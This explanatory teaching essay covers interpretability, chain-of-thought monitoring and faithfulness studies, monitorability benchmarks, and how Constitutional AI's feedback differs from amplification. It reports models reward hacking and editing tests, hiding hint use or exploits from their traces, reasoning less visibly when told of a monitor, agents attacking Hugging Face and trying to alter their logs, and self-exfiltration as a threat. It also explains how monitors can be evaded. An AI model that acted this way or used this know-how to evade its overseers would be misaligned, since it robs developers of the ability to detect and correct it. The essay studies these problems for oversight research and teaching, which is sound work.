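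These findings weaken the claim that latents are a network's true units. If most neurons are readable, there is less reason to train a second network to find better units. Arora, Wu and colleagues also found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents do. And because neurons are part of the original network, they don't depend on the random seed used to train an SAE.

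Neurons may not be the true units either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models by switching off weak neurons. For each word, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

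Superposition may also persist outside the neurons, in the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Developers train many SAEs on this stream. A large language model has far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions the neurons write along have to overlap there, even if each neuron is readable.

Anthropic's interpretability team, an early champion of the method, used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into components but now works more on immediate safety problems, such as catching misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

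### What a student infers from a label

By the earlier check, a latent whose label still holds after tests with reworded text and inserted words is a full instance of a feature in the first sense, a property of the input. It is at best a partial instance in the third sense until someone tests what the network does with it. Students tend to skip that test because a label such as "double-checking" sounds like the name of a part of the network.

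A latent labeled "double-checking" may respond to the word "wait" rather than to checking. A student who sees that the latent is inactive when a model gets a math problem wrong may conclude that the model never checked its answer, and propose turning the latent up. But the model may have checked its answer in other words, and turning the latent up may only make it write "wait" more often. The student could test whether the latent activates on "wait" in a cake recipe, and whether it stays active when a passage in which the model does check its work is reworded without "wait".

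The same mistake is more serious in a safety audit, where a student may conclude that the model is being honest because a latent labeled "deception" shows no activity. The features that SAEs missed in the artificial data were mostly rare, and an auditor is usually looking for something rare.

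## Chain-of-thought monitoring and interpretability

An auditor who doesn't trust a latent labeled "deception" could instead read the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, which is what the model wrote while it worked. A monitor, now commonly another language model, does this automatically and flags anything suspicious so that developers can block the action, replace it or look more closely. A teacher could mistake this for interpretability, since both seem to show what a model is thinking.

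### What each method reads

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes activations up through its layers once, which researchers call a forward pass. Within a pass, a late layer can't send its results back to an early one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the standard design, those results can reach the early layers only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass. A long enough calculation in which each step needs the result of the last therefore has to go through the text at some point.

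This makes the trace part of the computation, unlike an explanation the model writes afterwards. But each pass also does a lot of computation that isn't written out in the trace.

Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often write things like "Let's hack". If a coding agent writes this and then edits its tests, a monitor that flags the run is correct regardless of the model's internal computation. But an interpretability researcher who thinks that a certain direction in the activations made the agent cheat has to change that direction and see whether the cheating stops.

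| | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Text the model wrote, often together with its actions | Activations and weights |
| What it assumes | The behavior of concern leaves signs in the text that a reader can recognize | The researcher has found variables that the network uses |
| What would refute it | The monitor misses misconduct in runs where researchers know it happened | Changing the variable doesn't change the behavior as predicted |
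| How it fails | The model does the relevant reasoning without writing it, or writes something misleading | The label fits the examples but not the computation, or the method misses the variable that matters |

The monitor can also be too weak to recognize what it reads. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and advises developers to look for the first one that fails.

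### Plausible, faithful and monitorable traces

A trace is plausible if its steps convince a reader, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the answer. For a trace to be faithful, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires its steps to be sound, to include everything relevant that influenced the answer, and to make a difference to it. If researchers can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, that step made no difference.

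Monitorability is how well a reader can detect the behavior of concern, so it depends on the behavior and the reader as well as the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover whatever people can learn from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence.

An unfaithful trace can still reveal how a model got its answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* has a toy example in which a model is failing at a hard math problem, and its prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then goes back to the problem, asks what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The model made up the dream, so the trace is unfaithful by a strict standard, but anyone who knows the problem can see that 23 came from an unrelated sum.

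METR tested this with real models. It took math questions that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added a clue to each, so a correct answer meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue. OpenAI's o3 read the question, the trace and the answer, but not the prompt, and judged whether there had been a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs that didn't. It did about as well on clues so simple that the models could use them without writing out any reasoning, although those traces were often unfaithful.

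These rates are less reassuring when misconduct is rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 3,800 false alarms. Korbak and colleagues note that false alarms can be tolerable when the model can easily try again. METR also had the advantage of knowing what kind of behavior its detector should look for, and it used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues.

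### The 2025 hint experiment

Many people's doubts about traces began with an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen A, and another was a block of metadata that listed the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers counted the hint as used. They then checked whether the model had mentioned the hint in its trace.

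On average, as Barez and colleagues also report, Claude mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%. Per 1,000 answers that used a hint:

| Model | Mentioned the hint | Did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 250 | 750 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 390 | 610 |

A reader who looked only for an admission that a hint had influenced the answer would have missed most of the cases. This doesn't mean a monitor would have missed 750 in 1,000 acts of misconduct, because following a professor's suggestion isn't misconduct, and a monitor can look for other signs, as METR's detector did. The counts also leave out answers that didn't use a hint, so we can't use them to estimate how often a monitor would raise a false alarm.

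The hints were also very easy to use. METR found that three of them needed no written reasoning from any model it tested, so a model had little need to write about them. A hint also stays just as easy to use when the question gets harder. This may help explain why both models mentioned hints less often on GPQA's hard science questions than on an easier set (in relative terms, 44% less often for Claude and 32% for R1), even though harder questions might be expected to require more written reasoning.

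Even the first step, deciding whether a model used a hint, involves some guesswork. Suppose a model picks B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint then accounts for at least half of the B answers, but nobody can tell which ones. If the model is sampled only once with the hint and once without it, a change in its answer could be chance.

Another part of the experiment tested behavior closer to misconduct. Anthropic trained models in environments where they could exploit the reward. The models learned to do so, but in most cases they almost never mentioned the exploit in their traces. These exploits were also simple, so the result is most worrying for bad behavior that takes little thought. Both models in the table date from early 2025, so a teacher should present the rates as historical.

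### Whether a trace explains an answer

Barez and colleagues wrote their paper because they saw researchers treating traces as explanations. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret models. The count was 16 of 42 for medical papers and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that a model's chain of thought does not always show how it reached its answer. In a 2023 experiment, researchers arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. Models often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They justified the wrong answers in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern. In another case, a model miscalculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, without noting the change. Someone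 who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer, so the 13 must have come from computation that the steps did not show.

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace isn't enough to make a model interpretable. They want researchers to check traces against the network itself, for instance by changing activations and seeing whether the answer changes. Their position is milder than their title, since they would keep using traces for communication and accept that an incomplete trace can still offer insight.

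An earlier essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, objects that many of these tests instead measure whether the answer depends on the written text alone. For example, researchers might replace a model's trace with one claiming that everyone in France speaks Italian, then ask which language people speak in Paris. A model that answers "French" counts as unfaithful, even though the answer that follows from the trace is false and contradicts the model's own knowledge. The essay's author later called its account of the answer-position experiment confused, but the Paris argument concerns a different set of experiments, so the correction doesn't affect it.

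Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test doesn't distinguish unfaithful traces from incomplete ones. They ran it on three small open models, and at least 80% of the traces failed in every setting. For the traces that failed, they then made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned, but the share was much lower for Gemma 3.

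Zaman and Srivastava also sampled more traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 Gemma 3 traces mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but any nonzero chance grows with repeated sampling. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time. A monitor usually has only one trace. For the metadata hint, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

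Their causal evidence is better. They divided a hint's effect on the answer into a part that passes through the trace and a part that doesn't. Traces that never mentioned the hint still carried some of its influence. So a trace can help produce an answer without showing where the answer came from.

The third reply concerns reasoning that a model can't do without writing. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a need to think out loud from a tendency to do so. METR tested the need by giving models clues too complicated to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 such runs, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. The model in the toy example passes this looser standard because it showed its arithmetic, even though it lied about the source. METR's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 25% because the two tests used different clues and standards.

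An important question for safety is whether a model must write out its reasoning to carry out serious misconduct. Korbak and colleagues think it probably must in many of the worst cases, such as copying itself out of a developer's control while avoiding detection, but they call this an open question. When a model must write its reasoning out, the information will be somewhere in the text. So far people can usually understand that text, but there is no guarantee that they always will.

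Much of the disagreement comes from people using the trace for different purposes. A doctor checking whether a diagnosis depends on an accidental pattern in the scans needs a faithful trace, while a safety team screening thousands of runs for cheating needs only a revealing one.

### Where monitoring and interpretability meet

Korbak and colleagues give a good reason for grouping chain-of-thought monitoring with interpretability. Developers often reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so training shapes the reasoning trace only through the trace's effect on that answer. Training shapes activations the same way. Like activations, a trace may therefore contain things the model has been trained not to show in its answers, including an intent to misbehave.

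Korbak and colleagues treat monitoring and interpretability as separate tools. One of their suggestions is to check whether methods that look inside the network also pick out the words a monitor flags as important. Zaman and Srivastava did something related when they searched a model's activations for signs of a hint while it wrote text that never mentioned the hint. Korbak and colleagues also think interpretability needs further breakthroughs before developers can rely on it to oversee agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) agrees, and advises developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning until interpretability offers similar insight.

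Some writers count reading the trace as interpretability. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* compares it with sparse autoencoders. The essay argues that interpretability researchers would be thrilled with a tool that replaced part of a network, computed exactly the same thing and described its work in English, and that traces already offer this for long reasoning. But the comparison assumes that the English would nearly always fit what the model goes on to do, which is much of what the two sides dispute. Zaman and Srivastava also call the trace an interpretability tool, and worry that people will undervalue it.

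An interpretability researcher who attended a workshop on monitoring in July 2026 drew the opposite lesson. Developers adopted the chain of thought because it made models better at hard tasks, and it was lucky that people could read it. Some participants hoped to get models to put all their computation into words. The researcher thinks this is impossible because each forward pass does too much computation to write out, and would rather invest in ways of reading internal states. But the researcher admits that, as an interpretability specialist, they may be biased toward this approach, and isn't confident that existing tools will be enough.

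The day after the workshop, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The same researcher bet that the agents' traces would contain a detailed record of the attack. The later investigation by METR and Redwood researchers drew on the agents' reasoning, which is some support for the bet, but this doesn't show that a monitor would have stopped the attack in time.

Whether chain-of-thought monitoring counts as interpretability depends on how a teacher states the principle. If interpretability means studying a network's internal mechanisms, monitoring doesn't count, because the monitor never examines them. If it means learning how a model reached its answer from anything it produced along the way, monitoring partly counts, because the chain of thought may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness has to be checked for each kind of task.

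### Problems with the tests

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring reasoning traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's researchers measure this with tests described in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Their score multiplies the share of real cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. METR's detector would score about 0.96, while a monitor that flagged every run would score zero.

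Researchers who worked with the released tests found faults in all three types:

- Some tests change the prompt, usually by adding a hint. They work only on questions where the hint reliably changes the answer. For one DeepSeek model, that left about 3% of a set of 500 math problems. Different models also end up being compared on different questions.
- Some tests use problems with a few known solutions and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the trace. A model that invents a new solution and explains it openly will look hard to monitor.
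- Some tests set coding tasks with limits that should be impossible to meet, so that any program that passes counts as a cheat. The limits come from shrinking a known solution, and some of them can be met. For one task with a limit of 96 characters, a model wrote an honest program of 93.

In the last case, a monitor that correctly judged that the model hadn't cheated would lose points. When the critics counted only passes that clearly involved cheating, the monitorability score, which they calculated as the square root of OpenAI's product, rose by about 17 percentage points on the length tasks.

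The critics still consider the third type the most useful, because it is the only one designed to detect misconduct. The hint tests measure at best how well a model communicates what influenced it. A teacher who quotes a monitorability score should therefore say which type of test produced it.

### Visible reasoning at the end of 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might change. By the end of the year, it had begun to change. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which found that when the model misbehaved, its reasoning traces contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models.

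AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found the same trend across its pre-release tests of models. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

The most important of these findings for the argument about necessity is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could, without visible working, solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the figure was at most about six minutes. METR's result may still hold for reasoning that a model has to write out, but models now have to write out less of their reasoning.

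AISI also found that recent models can better control what their traces contain when researchers instruct them to, but it has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use. Models may also behave differently when they believe someone is watching. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predict text better after their initial training can reason better without a trace. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

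Monitoring still works in many cases. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs, their reasoning about doing so stayed readable, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. AISI considers monitoring most useful when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### What a student would get wrong

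If developers penalize traces that mention cheating, a model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. The developers may end up with a model that cheats as before and a monitor that no longer detects it. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers, other things being equal, not to train traces to "look nice". A student who thinks of the trace as a readout, like the display on a thermometer, may miss this risk and assume that training on it is harmless.

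Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't remove all the pressure on it. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to make its answers look good can also change the reasoning it writes. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a flawed reward as another cause.

Teaching that training on traces always does damage would overstate the evidence. OpenAI once accidentally graded traces during reinforcement learning and presented evidence that this had not harmed monitorability. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside review published by Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) improved monitorability by rewarding traces for being informative about the model's own output. They used no monitor in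 training, so the model could not be rewarded for satisfying one. The effect of training on traces seems to depend on what the reward favors, and a student relying on the thermometer picture would have no reason to ask about that.

The same student is likely to take a clean trace as proof of good behavior. Korbak and colleagues warn that it is weak evidence whenever the model could have done the harmful reasoning without writing it down, and the range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is growing. A student could also make the opposite mistake and reject all monitors, including detectors like METR's, after learning that Claude mentioned only a quarter of the hints it used.

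A trace can also lead someone to fix the wrong component. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a road sign. The car reports in its trace that there are no obstacles ahead. A student who believes the trace will conclude that the car detected nothing and ask for better sensors, when the fault is in how the car classifies what it detects.

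## AI feedback and amplification

AI feedback mainly makes labels cheaper, while amplification is an attempt to get good labels for questions that nobody can judge alone. A teacher can easily miss this difference and present AI feedback as a simple form of amplification, because both use AI to supervise AI, as does a monitor that reads another model's reasoning.

### How amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed amplification for tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system. One person can't take in enough of the problem to judge a design well, and it would take years to see how a design affects the city. But a person might manage with help from copies of an AI assistant, which could estimate the costs, look for risks and work out which travelers each design serves badly. The person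 could then weigh their answers.

Christiano and colleagues call the person $H$, the assistant $X$, and the team of one person and several copies of the assistant $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. Training has four parts, which run at the same time:

1. The person receives a question and asks the assistant several smaller ones. After seeing the assistant's answers, the person answers the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person, both in choosing the smaller questions and in combining the answers.
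3. The second model takes the person's place and, with the assistant's help, answers many more questions.
4. The assistant learns to give those final answers directly, without splitting anything.

In amplification, the assistant learns to imitate a team made up of a person and the assistant itself, so improving the assistant also improves what it imitates. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, learned in a similar way. It used its current network to search for better moves than the network would choose alone, then trained the network on the results. The rules of Go determine who won, but the only standard in amplification is how the person splits questions and combines answers.

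Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing tasks. In one, a table maps each of 64 items to another item, and the question is which item comes, say, 13 moves after a given one. The team asks the assistant which item comes after six moves, asks which comes six moves after that, and looks up the last move in the table. At first, the team can answer only questions about two or three moves. Once the assistant has learned those, the team can answer questions about four to seven moves, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

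The assistant learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers. The latter took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of splitting and combining per task. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They think people probably can, because organizations often outperform individuals and the split doesn't have to be efficient. The assistant can still learn from ten copies working together even if they do only slightly better than one.

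### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example of AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles and trained the assistant in two stages. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

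In the first stage, the researchers gave prompts designed to provoke harmful answers to a model trained only to be helpful. The model criticized its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times in all. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage is the AI feedback itself:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
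2. A separate feedback model sees both answers and one principle, and has to choose between them. The probability it gives each choice becomes the label.
3. The researchers combine about 183,000 of these labels with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, and fit a preference model to them as in RLHF.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to score well on the preference model.

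Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison somewhat favored the new method. The older labels probably rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers in which the assistant explained its objections.

AI labels don't prevent overoptimization. An assistant trained on them for too long became overly harsh, or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles behind the labels seemed to help.

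### Comparing the two methods

| | Amplification | AI feedback in Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the overseer's extra ability comes from | Several uses of the assistant, coordinated by a person | What the feedback model already knows, guided by a written principle |
| Whether anyone splits the question | Yes, and someone must combine the answers | No, the feedback model compares two whole answers |
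| Who makes the final judgment | The person, or a model trained to imitate the person's splitting and combining | The feedback model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness |
| Whether it claims to reach tasks people can't judge | Yes, this is its purpose, but the 2018 experiments didn't test it with people | Only if the supervisor's ability keeps pace and it stays aligned; the experiments covered harms that people could judge |

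The contrast in the third row is weaker than it looks, because amplification also relies mostly on a model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also notes that the human in the procedure needn't always be an actual human. But the model still imitates how a person breaks down a question. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the people who wrote the principles show the feedback model how to work through a hard case only through a few examples in its prompt.

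Each label depends on one of the 16 principles, chosen at random, and nobody combines 16 answers about the same pair. The principles therefore don't split the question of harm into 16 parts, though they might look as if they do. Using many principles made the preference model more robust, much as asking a question in several wordings would.

### An 80% judge and five easier questions

Collecting more labels from a model doesn't make them more accurate. If the model chooses the better of two answers 80% of the time, about 800 of its first 1,000 labels will be right, and about 800,000 of its first million.

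As with human raters, a model trained on an AI judge's labels can become more accurate than the judge if the judge's errors are random, but not if the judge always picks the longer answer when it is unsure. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias", which suggests that systematic errors like this are common.

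In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike describes an OpenAI experiment that supports the same conclusion. Strong models were trained on labels from weaker ones. They clearly outperformed the weaker models on a range of language tasks, but only barely at predicting which answer people prefer. Leike warns that people differ from small models, so the experiment is only an analogy for human supervision.

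Now suppose someone splits the question into five parts, and the final answer is right if all five parts are. If a checker is right about each part 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951$$

The team is right about 95% of the time on a question that the judge gets right 80% of the time. But this depends heavily on how easy the parts are and how many there are:

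| Parts | Accuracy on each part | Accuracy on the whole question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 80% |
| 25 | 99% | 78% |
| 25 | 99.8% | 95% |

Splitting each of the five parts into five more would therefore make things worse unless the new parts were even easier. Christiano and colleagues found that their teams were slightly less accurate on questions that needed more levels of splitting, because each answer relied on several answers from the level below.

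The 95% figure also assumes that the split is sound. If the five parts omit something decisive in one case out of ten and the final answer is wrong in those cases, accuracy falls to about 86%, and a checker who looks only at the parts will not notice the omissions.

Independence matters fairly little in this example. The team is right 95% of the time in the worst case, where no two errors fall on the same question, and 99% of the time if all five errors always fall on the same questions.

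Shared errors are dangerous when tests are supposed to back each other up. Suppose developers run five tests for a dangerous tendency, each of which would miss it 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five tests will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If the tests share a blind spot, all five could miss it as often as one case in five. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about shared errors in safety research done by AI agents, because the agents often share weights, training processes and data. A safety assessment could then be badly overconfident even if every piece of evidence in it was correct. They argue that existing methods of scalable oversight have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

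Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the 99% figure. Some parts of a hard question stay hard to judge. Even a seemingly mechanical task, such as testing a model for bad behavior, requires someone to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret each transcript. Training a model on human approval also leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. A checker who is right about 99% of ordinary answers may therefore do much worse on answers from a model trained to satisfy that checker.

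### Where courses and surveys put AI feedback

Scalable oversight covers any approach meant to supervise AI on tasks that people can't reliably judge without help. Amplification clearly qualifies, but teachers and researchers disagree about whether AI feedback does.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a widely used survey by Ji and colleagues, classes reinforcement learning from AI feedback under scalable oversight, as one kind of "RLxF", where the $x$ can be AI or a mixture of people and AI. The survey's online tutorial, copied on Longterm Wiki, calls RLxF "a naive form of Scalable Oversight". According to the survey, RLxF methods work by splitting large problems into smaller ones and can be regarded as simple cases of iterated amplification without the continual repetition.

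That description fits one of the survey's examples, in which people used AI to summarize books by breaking the job into a tree of smaller summaries. It doesn't fit the labeling stage of Constitutional AI, because repeating that process would not break the question into smaller ones. A student who relies on the survey will think the labeling stage lacks only repetition.

Educative's *The Alignment Engine*, a commercial lesson, also treats AI feedback and Constitutional AI as scalable oversight, then presents debate and iterated amplification as more advanced techniques. This order suggests that amplification is the next step up from AI feedback. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same broad heading but is clearer because it lists decomposition, feedback guided by principles, and debate as three different types.

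Other courses teach AI feedback and amplification separately. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, covers "human (or AI) feedback" in the third unit of *AI Alignment* and scalable oversight in the fourth. The reading list in *Unit 4* includes the amplification paper. MAIA introduces Constitutional AI several weeks before it teaches scalable oversight through debate, task decomposition and weak-to-strong generalization (training strong models on weaker supervisors' labels).

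### The case for kinship

There are good reasons to group Constitutional AI with amplification. Bai and colleagues describe Constitutional AI as "an extreme form of scaled supervision" and cite the amplification paper as an earlier proposal for scaling supervision. Both methods also rely on work being easier to judge than to do, which is often true for people and may be true for models.

The first stage of Constitutional AI most closely resembles amplification. A model improves its first answer by criticizing and rewriting it, and another model then learns to produce the improved answer directly. In amplification, an assistant similarly learns to imitate the answers of a team, but a person coordinates the team's work.

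Even here, the critique may not play the same role as a smaller question in amplification. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. One critique was that a reply about shoplifting might be too intense for young children, although the prompt didn't mention any children. Large models did about as well when the researchers skipped the critique and just asked for a rewrite, while critiques helped small models more.

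Developers could also combine the two methods, using amplification to produce judgments and RLAIF to train on them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a team's judgments could define a reward for reinforcement learning instead of providing answers to imitate. The team would then replace the feedback model, and the rest of the RLAIF procedure could stay the same.

By the earlier check, the labeling stage of Constitutional AI is not amplification, because nobody splits the question or combines the parts. It is a partial instance of scalable oversight. Bai and colleagues hoped such methods would help supervise very capable systems, but they tested theirs on answers that crowdworkers could judge.

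### Why AI feedback works

*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, argues that models can improve themselves only if good behavior is easier to verify than to generate. A model might write an insulting reply and still recognize the insult when asked to look for one. Bai and colleagues reported some evidence for this in 2022. On 438 test questions, large models that reasoned step by step judged which of two answers was better almost as accurately as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

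Another explanation is that the judge is often a better model than the one being trained. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* reports a critique that many of the gains from AI feedback may come from using a much stronger model as the judge. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites an experiment in which AI feedback worked even though the judge and the model being trained started from the same model. A stronger judge is therefore not essential, but it could still account for much of the improvement in other cases.

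The two explanations have different implications for the most capable model in the world. If AI feedback works because judging is easier, that model could still learn something from its own labels. If it works because the judge is stronger, there is no stronger judge to use. In either case, the judge's reasoning and calibration limit how useful its feedback is, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

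Current practice is consistent with this limit. Lambert writes that synthetic data, including AI labels, dominates where models are more reliable than people, but that people remain essential at the edge of what models can do. Leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies have found that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones.

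### Tests of decomposition and critique

Recent tests give amplification some support, mostly on questions with known answers. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to check factual claims by splitting them into small questions that a person could audit. Across 11 benchmarks, it matched systems four times its size and a much larger leading model. But the researchers supplied the relevant evidence for each claim, so the model only had to decide whether that evidence supported or refuted it. The result shows that splitting a claim well can partly make up for a weaker model, but not whether splitting can settle a question that nobody knows how to answer.

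Experiments with people are less conclusive. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered exam and reading questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and did substantially better than either the assistant or people working alone. Leike's team at OpenAI later trained critic models to point out bugs in code. The critics found more bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, at least of the kind they had trained on. When people used the critics to decide whether a program was correct, their accuracy rose on average, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike's verdict was a "resounding 'maybe'".

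*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that critics can also invent problems. It uses debate to produce reward labels, combining an oversight method with AI feedback roughly as Christiano and colleagues suggested. It also cites experiments in which supervisors oversaw stronger systems in four games. For a given gap in ability, debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

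*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) still lists which tasks can usefully be split as an open question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of leading developers using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. AI feedback, by contrast, is a routine part of training. A student who treats AI feedback and amplification as one method could easily mistake the wide use of AI feedback for evidence that amplification works.

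### Asking for a million labels

Suppose a student has to train a model to choose between transit designs that no person can reliably compare. The student may propose writing a principle such as "choose the design that serves the city better", having a model label a million pairs, and training on the labels. If AI feedback is amplification, this should work, because amplification was designed for tasks like this.

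But the feedback model would judge each pair of transit designs quickly and as a whole, so the labels would be only as good as those quick judgments. If the trained model then chose badly, the student would probably ask for more labels or clearer principles, but neither would give the feedback model information about maintenance costs or which neighborhoods lose a bus route. The student could instead have a person and several assistants work through those questions separately, after first testing the procedure on old designs whose results are known.

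AI feedback can sometimes be better than human judgment, and another student might wrongly rule this out after learning that the two methods differ. A model may know more about transit than any available rater and give better labels, but it is hard to find out whether it does. Bai and colleagues could ask crowdworkers whether their assistant was harmless. Asking crowdworkers about the transit designs, however, would only show how often the model agrees with people who can't tell which design is better.

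## Writing the flag that says where an example departs from its principle

A teacher who has concluded that AI feedback isn't amplification still has to tell the class, often when the lesson's reading equates the two. A flag does this in two or three sentences beside the example. Science teachers do something similar when they tell students where an analogy stops working, and they have been collecting advice about it for decades.

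### Advice on teaching with analogies

Glynn's Teaching-With-Analogies model of 1991 has six steps. USC's *Teaching with Analogies*, a guide for instructors, illustrates them by comparing a cell to a Lego:

1. Introduce the new concept.
2. Remind students what they know about the familiar one.
3. Identify the relevant features of both.
4. Connect the features that are similar.
5. Indicate where the analogy breaks down.
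6. Draw conclusions about the new concept.

This order makes sense because students hear about the limits before they draw conclusions. In a lesson on reward hacking, the teacher would explain where Goodhart's law may not fit before asking what the developers should change.

Gray and Holyoak, in *Teaching by Analogy*, recommend five principles:

- Use a familiar source and explain fully how it corresponds to the new idea.
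- Highlight the causal structure that examples share, with diagrams, gestures and words.
- Explain what mathematical operations mean in terms of the things they describe.
- Present comparisons in a way that reduces mental effort, when appropriate.
- Once students have some skill, let them draw inferences themselves.

As part of the first principle, Gray and Holyoak advise instructors to point out which aspects of the familiar thing are irrelevant to the analogy. A restaurant kitchen is a useful model of a cell, for instance, but the instructor should add that kitchens don't reproduce by dividing.

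Experts disagree about how closely an analogy should match the new concept. USC recommends analogies that share as many features with it as possible. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* recommends more distant ones, because students carry too much over from a close match. For example, students told that bacterial conjugation (in which bacteria pass on DNA) is like sexual reproduction may conclude that bacteria have sexes. Flags are more important for the five alignment pairings because these are all close matches, and a teacher can't swap them for distant ones in a course about the methods themselves.

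### What 75 teaching assistants left out

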